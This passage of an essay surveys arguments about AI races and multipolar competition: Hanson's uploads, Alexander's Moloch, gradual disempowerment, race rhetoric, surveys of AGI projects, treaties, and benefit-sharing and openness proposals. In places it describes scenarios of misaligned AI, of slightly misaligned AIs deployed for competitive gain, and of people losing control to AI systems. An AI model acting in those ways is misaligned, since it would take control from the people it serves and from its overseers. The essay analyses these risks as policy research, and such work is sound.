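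Hanson mainly argued that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. An upload could agree, before being copied, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer support itself. Similarly, farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land. Hanson conceded that copies of one intensively trained worker would find it a little easier to coordinate, and he expected organisations to grow somewhat, but not to the size of a civilisation.

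This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would merge into a singleton. It is a weaker reply to the fear that competition would destroy what people value, since Hanson's uploads still live at subsistence level and still end when they no longer earn enough to cover their costs. It also mostly fails to answer the war example, because no court enforces contracts between hostile powers.

Contracts and property also have to be enforceable inside computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. An upload needs processor time as a person needs food and a body. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time, but is more likely to upset the balance between states if thieves can easily take it.

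Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would probably be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they favoured scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that the first population of emulations is larger. They thought publishing the software would help if the computers can be kept secure, but might be dangerous otherwise.

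### Moloch

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, generalised the argument well beyond uploads. In a competition to get more of one thing, somebody finds that sacrificing another value gives an advantage. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and those who refuse die out, until everyone has made it and nobody is ahead any more. Alexander called this a multipolar trap. He represented it with Moloch, the god to whom parents sacrificed children, drawing on a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch's bargain is: "throw what you love most into the flames, and I can grant you power".

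The essay describes fourteen such traps, by Zvi's count in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. One concerns a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one they all earn $700. But any farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. The trap does not depend on the farmers being ignorant or especially wicked.

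Alexander gave four reasons why competition had not already destroyed everything people enjoy. Societies sometimes have more resources than they need to survive. Workers have physical limits, and even a slave has to eat and sleep. Firms and politicians often compete by giving people what they want. And people coordinate, for example through governments. He thought technology could undermine the first three, since copied minds use up any surplus, need no sleep, and may replace people as workers and customers. Only coordination would then remain, and he doubted that it could withstand competitors from outside. He hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that would keep competition within bounds.

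A Gardener is a kind of singleton, but Alexander arrived at it for a different reason from Yudkowsky, who expected a singleton because a single project would pull ahead. Hanson had accepted part of Alexander's reasoning long before, writing in a 2003 message to the Extropians' list that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he said that the character of our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He and Alexander largely agreed about what would happen without coordination but disagreed about how bad it would be.

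### Whether fitness has to drive out value

All these arguments start from the claim that competition selects for fitness and conclude that what people value disappears. The conclusion does not follow automatically, and how far it holds depends partly on arithmetic.

Suppose two populations of equal size grow by reinvesting their income, but one reinvests everything and the other spends 10% on things it enjoys. By the time the first has doubled ten times, the second holds a third of the total. Growth cannot go on forever, however. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so about 44 doublings would reach the Sun's entire output. By then the population that spends 10% would hold about 4.5% of the total, while one that spends only 1% would hold 42%. Even 4.5% of the Sun's output is hundreds of billions of times what humanity uses now. A small taste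 for pleasure would therefore survive with a reduced share, unless the larger population took that share by force.

A patient population need not lose even that much. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman, who had described the superorganisms, imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time (2012). The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. He concluded that the Locusts would have little advantage, because the Eudaimonians can expand just as fast and create the happy lives later, on the territory they have claimed.

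The reply works for minds that plan ahead and keep their values. It fails if competition changes those values along the way, as Shulman had feared when he wrote about uploads forced into risky alterations. A civilisation that postpones happiness for ten thousand years has to be sure that its descendants will still want happiness, and it has to be able to defend its territory while it builds.

The remaining hope is cooperation. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish is almost enough to change the result. In the lake example, it is not quite enough. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $299 but costs the other 999 farmers $999 between them. If he values their money at one twentieth of his own, their loss weighs only about $50 with him. He would need to value it at about 30% of his own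 to keep the filter on. But a farmer who won't give up $300 for his neighbours may still vote for an inspector. If each farm pays $10 a month, that raises $10,000 a month for inspections, and a $300 fine makes cheating pointless.

Farmers on one lake can hire an inspector because they live under one government. Rival states have no common government, which is why Shulman and Alexander both worried about competition from abroad. Fudenberg and Koh's models of AI firms suggest that restraint can still be stable among a few rivals who can watch each other. Restraint is much harder to maintain with millions of competitors, or when anyone who cheats secretly for a month can double in size before the others notice.

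### Gradual disempowerment

Most of these arguments concern uploads, which do not exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about ordinary AI systems that keep improving, without assuming a sudden jump in ability or an AI that plots to seize power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, calls them a new class of scenario. Their application to ordinary AI is new, but Bostrom's 2004 paper had already described how competitors displace anyone who holds back.

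Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A customer can buy coffee because many people want to earn a living, and she has money to pay for it because somebody wants her work. If AI does the work, the economy will no longer need people in this way, which has never happened before.

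They give four reasons why firms would replace people anyway:

- A firm that insists on human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals.
- AI workers are cheap to copy, while people take years to train.
- Employers of people pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules that hardly apply to AI.
- Once a skill looks likely to be automated, people stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which makes automation more necessary.

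The effects spread from one system to another. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and firms made rich by AI can pay to influence the law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 5%, people are fifty times richer but no longer decide what most of the economy does. If AI firms also bid up the price of land and energy two-hundredfold, people can afford only a quarter as much of either as before, and may struggle to feed themselves despite the growth. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

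*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that some people will still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. Here Hanson's falling wage is a reason for optimism. Competition explains why an owner would let an AI manage her money without supervision, but not why she would let it keep the profits.

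The reply also gives a reason to doubt that rivalry could take control away from the people at the top. A few dozen people would lead the main AI companies and states. If their AIs were honest and capable, those AIs would warn them that they were about to lose control, and so small a group could probably agree to stop. The author therefore guesses that a disaster for everybody despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not want).

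The author then tries to make the strongest possible case for the other side. In this scenario there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt the models for customers. Each customer gains on its rivals by using slightly misaligned AI, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AIs deserve a share of the world or that the distant future does not matter. Those who object build fewer companies and slowly lose ground. The author finds this version more convincing than expected. It closely resembles the older arguments, because selection changes people's beliefs as it changes Shulman's uploads.

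The dispute is mainly over whether everyone or nearly everyone would lose power. The reply makes a good case that some owners and officials would keep their power, but acknowledges that competition could take it from the rest without anyone planning it. In the United States, the poorer half of households own about 2.5% of household wealth, so income from capital would do little to protect them unless the people who kept power chose to share it.

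## The view that talk of a race is itself the danger

The writers covered so far assumed rivalry between developers and asked where it would lead. In 2017 and 2018 a few researchers asked how such a rivalry starts, and answered in part that talk of a race can cause one. A minister who keeps hearing that her country is in an AI race may start to fund and hurry projects as if it were, which gives other countries a real reason to hurry too.

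Talk of a race was common in 2017. That summer the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) notes that the plan closely resembled US reports published under President Obama and may have derived from them. In September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that this would not be a good outcome and that Russia would share its technology, as it does with nuclear technology. According to Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, these reassurances got little attention. The first remark rattled Elon Musk, and in a CNN op-ed (2017), someone who had written a Harvard report on AI and national security agreed with him that each country was pursuing AI superiority.

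### Rhetoric, race and victory

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They finished the paper two months after Putin's remark, and it shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. They wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states were announcing ambitions to lead.

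Talk of a race can do harm before anyone is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, describes how ethical considerations come to look like "impediments" that a country has to remove. A three-month safety review is routine for a hospital buying software, but an official who believes she is in a race sees it as giving the enemy three months.

In an actual race, developers feel pressure to cut corners on safety and governance even if nobody calls it a race, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the risk of conflict could rise as well. Winning brings a separate danger. In *AGI*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what would happen if somebody won, and he listed concentration of power among his concerns. Even if two laboratories raced without skipping a single test, one company could end up with more power than anybody can check, and safety rules would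 not help with that.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration and responsible progress, and discussed what researchers could do to help. For example, a government might present the same budget as a way to find tumours earlier or to overtake China. The first description gives other countries a reason to join the project, while the second gives them a reason to copy it in secret.

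### When words can change the outcome

Whether talk can start a race depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to finish testing or skip it, with these payoffs for one of them:

| | Rival finishes testing | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finish testing | 10 | 2 |
| Skip testing | 8 | 5 |

The laboratory does best by finishing its tests if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will do the same, so at 70% it finishes. If a year of headlines about a race lowers its confidence to 50%, it skips the tests, and so does a rival that has read the same headlines. Each then gets 5 instead of 10, although only their expectations of each other have changed.

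If the payoff for skipping while the rival tests rises from 8 to 12, skipping is the better choice whatever the rival does, and changing the vocabulary will not help. Political scientists call the game with the payoff of 8 a stag hunt and the game with the payoff of 12 a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the dispute over race talk is about which of them AI development resembles. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate levels of danger, so expectations could determine which one occurs.

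Talk of a race could also add to the danger by increasing enmity between developers, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman advised them to reduce. In their model, enmity can matter much more when teams know nothing about anyone's ability than when each team knows its own. The effect of hostile language might therefore be large or small, and nobody has measured how much a speech changes enmity.

### Pressure from outside

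Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had a related worry about how people address developers. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward developers from outside, from intrinsic ones, which make them want to build beneficial AI. A law or subsidy usually implies that developers would otherwise choose badly. Developers react to that implication, and Baum wrote in a 2016 working-paper version that such reactions can determine whether the measure succeeds.

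Outside pressure can therefore backfire. The best-known example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, where the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied what happened when some centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A laboratory might similarly come to treat a safety requirement as just a condition for going ahead, and stop asking whether its system is safe once it has complied.

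Baum recommended cultivating norms, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing messages appealingly, and stigmatizing harmful designs. Stigma is the risky one, since people who feel accused of recklessness may stop listening. He drew his evidence from other subjects, such as environmental protection, because there was little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI. He was therefore arguing by analogy, and his argument does not show that developers would resist regulation more than other industries have.

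### Was anyone racing in 2017?

Baum (2017) also searched journals, conference proceedings, websites and news articles for projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 45 active projects. They were in 30 countries, though most were in the United States and nearly all in the United States or an allied country. The three largest were DeepMind, the Human Brain Project in Lausanne and OpenAI.

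The 45 projects in Baum's survey looked little like two opposing military blocs. Few had military connections, and most of those that did were American academic groups with military funding. Many projects shared staff or a parent organisation, or worked together. All six projects in China were small. The only projects entirely outside the United States and its allies were in China and Russia, and these had strong academic or Western ties.

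That count was too low. When Fitzgerald and colleagues searched again in 2020 with more methods, they found 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the original search had missed at least 25. They counted 72 projects active in 2020. Nine had military connections, fewer than in 2017, and these were mostly for basic research. Twenty were multinational, and six of these operated in both China and the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government projects and concluded that no government seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage.

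That is fairly good evidence against a race between states at the time, though a survey of public sources, mainly in English, would not find a secret programme. It is weaker evidence against a race between companies. OpenAI's founders already had a competitor in mind in 2015, when Sam Altman suggested in an email to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to build it first. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit.

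The survey also complicates the link between racing and carelessness. Most projects were not active on safety, and academic ones were especially inactive, although universities presumably had less to gain than companies from finishing first. Corporate projects that spoke of benefiting humanity were more likely to work on safety. The neglect of safety in 2017 seems to have come largely from people who did not think the danger was real or near, and calmer language about competition would not have changed their minds.

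### Incentives that need no slogan

The main reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that developers have reasons to hurry whether or not anyone calls the situation a race. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), an economics discussion paper, gives two. The first firm to succeed may take the whole market, and a technology that makes labour much more productive would be enormously valuable because labour's share of GDP is about two thirds. In an economy of $20 trillion, 1% of that share is more than $130 billion a year.

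In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described companies competing at the expense of safety in American steamboats, meatpacking and garment factories, where owners could leave others to bear the harm from accidents. They thought such races were common and that governments knew how to regulate them. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, after boiler explosions had killed many passengers. Legislators could do this only because they recognised that competition was part of the problem, which they could not have done if they had avoided the subject for fear of encouraging it.

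The precedent is weakest for military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their analysis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but finding this difficult beyond a single state. Rhetoric may therefore matter more between governments, which have no common legislature. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, only a very hostile trailing state gambles on a risky technology before it catches up, and rhetoric can affect that hostility.

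### Kennedy and the missile gap

The missile gap, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used as an example of a race, is also a useful test of whether talk of a race matters. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1980 book on the decision, the strategic scholar Desmond Ball traced that number largely to bargaining within Washington and the political legacy of the gap, more than to the size of the Soviet arsenal.

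This supports the people who worry about rhetoric, because a false story helped to produce a real build-up and persisted after it was refuted. But it does not show that talk can create a race from nothing, because the two countries were already enemies with nuclear weapons, and the Air Force wanted more missiles for its own reasons. The error also began with Khrushchev's boasts and poor intelligence, and it took photographs to correct it.

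Kennedy later talked about the race differently. In June 1963 he described both countries as caught in a cycle in which suspicion on one side bred suspicion on the other. He acknowledged the arms race but presented it as a problem the two sides shared. Within two months they had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments, so the speech was not the only reason for the treaty, but it is hard to see how he could have argued for one without mentioning the race.

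### The race frame since 2018

Race talk did reach policymakers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that senior officials in the Biden administration became concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Ideas such as short timelines, fast takeoffs and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington, and combined with the existing story of a race with China to produce a strategy of stopping China from building AGI first. One of the officials, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed partly to warn about AI had become reasons to build it sooner. But officials had also seen ChatGPT for themselves, so these ideas probably explain the form of the policy better than they explain the alarm.

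Companies also found race language useful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how advocates used it to resist slower development and stronger regulation, increasingly on behalf of the largest firms. The simple game above leaves out this harm, which arises because some people gain when everybody believes in a race.

Many analysts think the word "race" is inaccurate. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. No country won a race for electricity, and countries gained from it over decades according to how well they used it. According to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), participants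 at a 2025 conference in Philadelphia criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined. By contrast, oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, regards the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post".

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, offers a way to sort out this disagreement. Being first with the atomic bomb mattered in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race then depends on whether it will be a weapon greater than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage. Neither question is about language, although the language people use can make a long contest feel like a struggle for survival.

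*Against racing to AGI* (2025) more directly disputes the incentives to race. It argues that racing increases the risk of nuclear instability and undermines safety research, that the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that cooperation could protect a country from a dominant rival at much lower risk. If this is right, even a selfish government would be wrong to race, and persuading officials of this could do more than asking them to avoid the word "race". But officials may judge the risks differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that some could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

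By 2026 few people argued that the competition was only talk. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), contributors to a Cambridge anthology still maintained that the race framing is powerful because it can become self-fulfilling. A companion essay from the same school conceded that dismissing the competition would be naive, but criticized the story about two countries for hiding what the others are doing. The essay draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, where much of the world works on AI governance with no prospect of leading.

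Expectations probably matter most while nobody knows who is ahead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with the RAND Corporation, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. These sources of risk are hard to separate, because a government that doesn't know how far its rival has got has to act on rumours, boasts and guesses, as the United States did between Sputnik and the first satellite photographs.

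## Proposals to prevent or slow a race

Before 2019, several writers hoped that AI rivals could monitor each other, so that none would rush out of ignorance about the others' progress. Satellite photographs had done this in the Cold War, when they let American officials count Soviet missiles and corrected the belief in a missile gap. Other writers proposed sharing the benefits of AI among the competitors, merging the competitors, or putting an AI system in charge of them all.

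### Treaties and inspectors

Some authors wanted regulators to slow AI development so that there would be time to make it safe. Enthusiasts replied that countries compete, so any country that slowed down would lose the work to another, and some cited the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked how good that comparison is.

In a 2011 outline, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, so one more nuclear power does not threaten everyone, whereas a project that sets off an intelligence explosion does, either by accident or by making one state dominant.

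A bomb requires rare materials and large, specialised equipment, but they wrote that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines in every country that signed. Punishment would also be a poor deterrent. Suppose a state gains 10 units by breaking an ordinary treaty and loses 100 if it is sanctioned. Inspectors then deter cheating if they catch more than one cheat in ten. But a state whose secret AI project succeeds might be strong enough to ignore sanctions, so inspectors would have to catch it before it finished.

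Shulman and Armstrong thought governments would accept a ban on AI development only if they had strong evidence of a very high danger in the near term, because they would have to give up peaceful benefits such as better medicine and faster growth to avoid a distant and unfamiliar risk. They saw more promise in an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety measures and gave every power a share of the benefits.

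Early AI systems might make such an agreement enforceable. If the first systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. This would not require a treaty, but it would come too late to slow the race to build those first systems. Shulman and Armstrong themselves expected the most optimistic or reckless powers to be more likely to lead that race.

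In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik called verification a historic weak point of nuclear arms control, since a state that does not check its rival well enough may disarm while the rival arms. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, a commenter credited Shulman's paper with suggesting lie detection, but doubted that governments would tolerate it "even when the future of the galaxy is at stake".

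The economist James Miller joined that discussion with imaginary speeches by an American president, taken from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, the president considers letting China and the United States monitor each other's AI programmes, then realises that each would build a fake programme for the other to watch and hide the real one, which needs only twenty engineers. In another, the Chinese programme is large enough for American spies to find, and the president orders his generals to bomb it. If small programmes are easy to hide and large ones risk being attacked, even a state that intends to honour an agreement has a reason to keep its programme small and secret.

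Miller's guess of twenty engineers has so far been a poor one. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that a satellite can photograph. This makes AI more like nuclear technology than Shulman and Armstrong expected, because inspectors could count the chips. Governments already try to control them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this restriction is one-sided, and neither country has agreed to inspections. Counting chips also would not show what they are computing, and better methods might one day let a small hidden cluster do the work of a large one.

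### Less hostile rivals

Tomasik expected governments to take over AI before anyone finished developing it, confiscating it from Google or Facebook if necessary, but they had not done so by late 2026. He thought a race between governments could easily be better than a race among a dozen private developers, because so many firms might never coordinate.

His remedies included stronger international institutions, better treaties, trade and less nationalism. He wrote that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. This is the zero-enmity case in the 2013 model. He suspected that direct research on safe AI was a better use of money, but thought work on cooperation would appeal to donors who did not want to fund that research.

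He saw little encouragement in the history of arms control, quoting Ted Greenwood's 1986 conclusion that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to make. Greenwood found only one agreement that might have held back the Soviet Union, the SALT II limit on how many warheads an existing missile could carry. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a global agreement on AI weapons would fail for the same reasons as nuclear disarmament: the weapons bring prestige, and no international body could verify a ban.

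The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he had discussed advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point. Their consensus was that the American military would not try to prevent it, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

In a discussion of nanotechnology, Tomasik argued that states had successfully banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. These bans are weak precedents for AI because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban.

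### One guardian or one project

If states cannot police each other, a machine might be able to do it. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", with intelligence somewhat above the human level, worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and its programming would discourage it from changing its own goals or quickly making itself smarter. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. The purpose was to give people time to understand the subject before anyone went further.

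The Nanny AI plan works only if someone can build a machine that is strong enough to police the world and reliable enough to give up power on schedule. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making it safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a Friendly AI, the task it was supposed to postpone. The plan might also start a race of its own, because whoever wrote the Nanny's goals would be setting rules for the whole world for up to two centuries, and governments would not want to leave that to a rival.

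In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom favored reducing the number of competitors by having them work together. Partners in one project have less reason to hurry, can spend more on safety, can share what they learn about controlling AI and are less likely to fight. States have run large scientific projects together, such as the International Space Station, but those projects did not have to keep dangerous secrets. Bostrom thought a joint AI project might need extreme security, with researchers cut off from the outside world until they finished.

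When two allied laboratories merge, they stop racing each other, but a third country may see a larger opponent and speed up its own work. If everyone joins the merger, no outside competitor remains to catch the project's mistakes or resist its directors.

This is partly why Bostrom proposed the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought developers could adopt it voluntarily at first and governments could later write it into law. One form would be a "windfall clause", in which a company promises to share out nearly all its profits above some level, such as a trillion dollars a year. A company that signs early, when it sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever earning that much, gives up very little expected profit, and signing might improve its reputation straight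 away.

### Sharing the prize

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) made a fuller case for sharing. They described a race as a coordination failure, and added that it would discourage developers from using control methods that need a lot of computing power.

One of their arguments for sharing is fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk if somebody built a superintelligence, so she should also get a share of the gains. Another is that nobody knows who will build advanced AI, and most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Nearly everyone would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand to share, as people buy insurance before a fire.

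Their last argument is that generosity would become cheap. They imagine an economy in which 5% of world output could pay everybody $40,000 a year. At 2018 population levels, that requires total output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or about six doublings. Six doublings would take some two centuries at the past century's pace of about 35 years each, but only half a year if output doubled every month, as Hanson thought possible with uploads.

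Bostrom and colleagues' reasons for sharing the gains applied whether or not there was a race, but sharing would also weaken the motive to race. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and one considers skipping some tests. This would add a 5% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, but otherwise raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Skipping the tests raises the laboratory's expected gain from 50 to 57 if the winner keeps everything, but lowers it to 49.4 if the two have agreed that the winner gets 60 and the loser 40.

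An agreement to share the winner's profits needs someone to enforce it. Shulman and Armstrong had warned that a successful cheat might be able to ignore sanctions, and such a winner could ignore a sharing agreement too. Money is also easier to divide than power, so a government that fears foreign domination may not feel much safer if the dominant country promises it 40% of the profits.

OpenAI has tried something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter of the company instead. The nonprofit may gain from the exchange, but OpenAI removed the cap long before any investor's profits had reached it.

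### Publishing the research

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they presented open research partly as protection against a few people controlling AI. Scott Alexander objected within days that publishing the research would also give powerful AI to the least careful people.

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as several questions, since developers can be open about different things. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, because others could immediately use and improve published methods and sell cheaper products, and no single company could charge a monopoly price.

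Publishing methods becomes dangerous when somebody is close to building very advanced AI, because it can shrink the leader's lead. Suppose a thorough set of safety tests takes six months. A laboratory that is nine months ahead can run the tests and still finish three months before its nearest rival. If it has published its methods and is only two months ahead, running the tests would put it four months behind. Every laboratory might want to run them, but none could do so without falling behind. Similarly, the leader can use a safety method that halves an AI's speed only if nobody has an equally good system without it.

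Bostrom thought openness about source code and basic science might be harmful around the time advanced AI is introduced. He favoured openness about safety techniques, which help careless developers as well as careful ones, and about a project's goals, which let outsiders judge whether it threatens them. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, because a team that learns it is far behind may give up, while one that learns it is close may cut corners to catch up.

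Whether slowing down is desirable also depends on whose interests count. People alive today gain from fast progress, because a medicine that arrives in thirty years will be too late for many of them. Future generations lose little by waiting, and a catastrophe caused by haste would deprive them of everything.

Tomasik questioned one part of the case for sharing research. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that racing teams would not tell each other what they had learned about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that they would not share discoveries about making AI more capable either, so secrecy slows both kinds of progress and its net effect is unclear. It is also hard to share safety research without advancing capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI from human judgements about its behaviour, partly as safety work. Five years later the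 technique helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which intensified the competition.

OpenAI moved away from publishing. In its Charter, released in April 2018, it wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. A year later it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) looked back on the worry behind this delay as misplaced, but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing one system after another so that society can adapt to each. Iterative deployment gives the public early access to products while the methods stay private. It also regularly shows rivals what OpenAI can do, which is the kind of openness Bostrom was unsure about.

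### Promises made in advance

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives to Asilomar in California, where they adopted 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants agreed with it. Under the fifth, teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", and the 23rd closely follows Bostrom's common good principle. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Musk both signed the list. In 2023 Musk founded another AI company to compete with DeepMind and OpenAI.

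Principle 5 describes good behaviour but gives no one a reason to follow it. It does not define the standards, and nobody checks whether teams meet them. A developer that fully supports the principle may still cut corners if it suspects that others are.

In 2018 GoodAI, a Prague company, offered $15,000 in prizes for ideas on solving the AI race. Ehrik Aldana's entry, one of the top scorers, used games such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to analyse how states might coordinate. Among the runners-up, who received smaller prizes, Gordon Worley proposed that developers regulate themselves through a body of their own. Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho, also runners-up, jointly proposed a guild of AI engineers.

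The guild idea relies on good engineers being scarce, which could give them power over their employers if they acted together. They may lose that power if AI systems take over much of their work. No such guild controls the industry, although engineers do disagree with their employers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that in November 2026 many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

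In its Charter, OpenAI made the most specific promise of the period. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

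In the 2013 model, a runner-up's promise to stand down could make the leader safer. If the leader has capability 0.8, the runner-up 0.5 and a third team 0.3, with every capability public and enmity at its maximum, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the runner-up stands down. The third team is then the leader's closest rival, so the benefit is small if several teams are close together and only one has made the promise.

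Under its Charter, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough, whether it was close enough to building AGI and whether OpenAI was behind, and it could easily put off each judgement. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, so it was promising to help a rival that got ahead while trying to make sure that none did.

The promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the company does not appear to have invoked it. Altman's five principles of April 2026 do not repeat it. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could include a joint pause, which the Charter does not mention, but Altman did not specify what would trigger this cooperation or say that OpenAI would stop competing.

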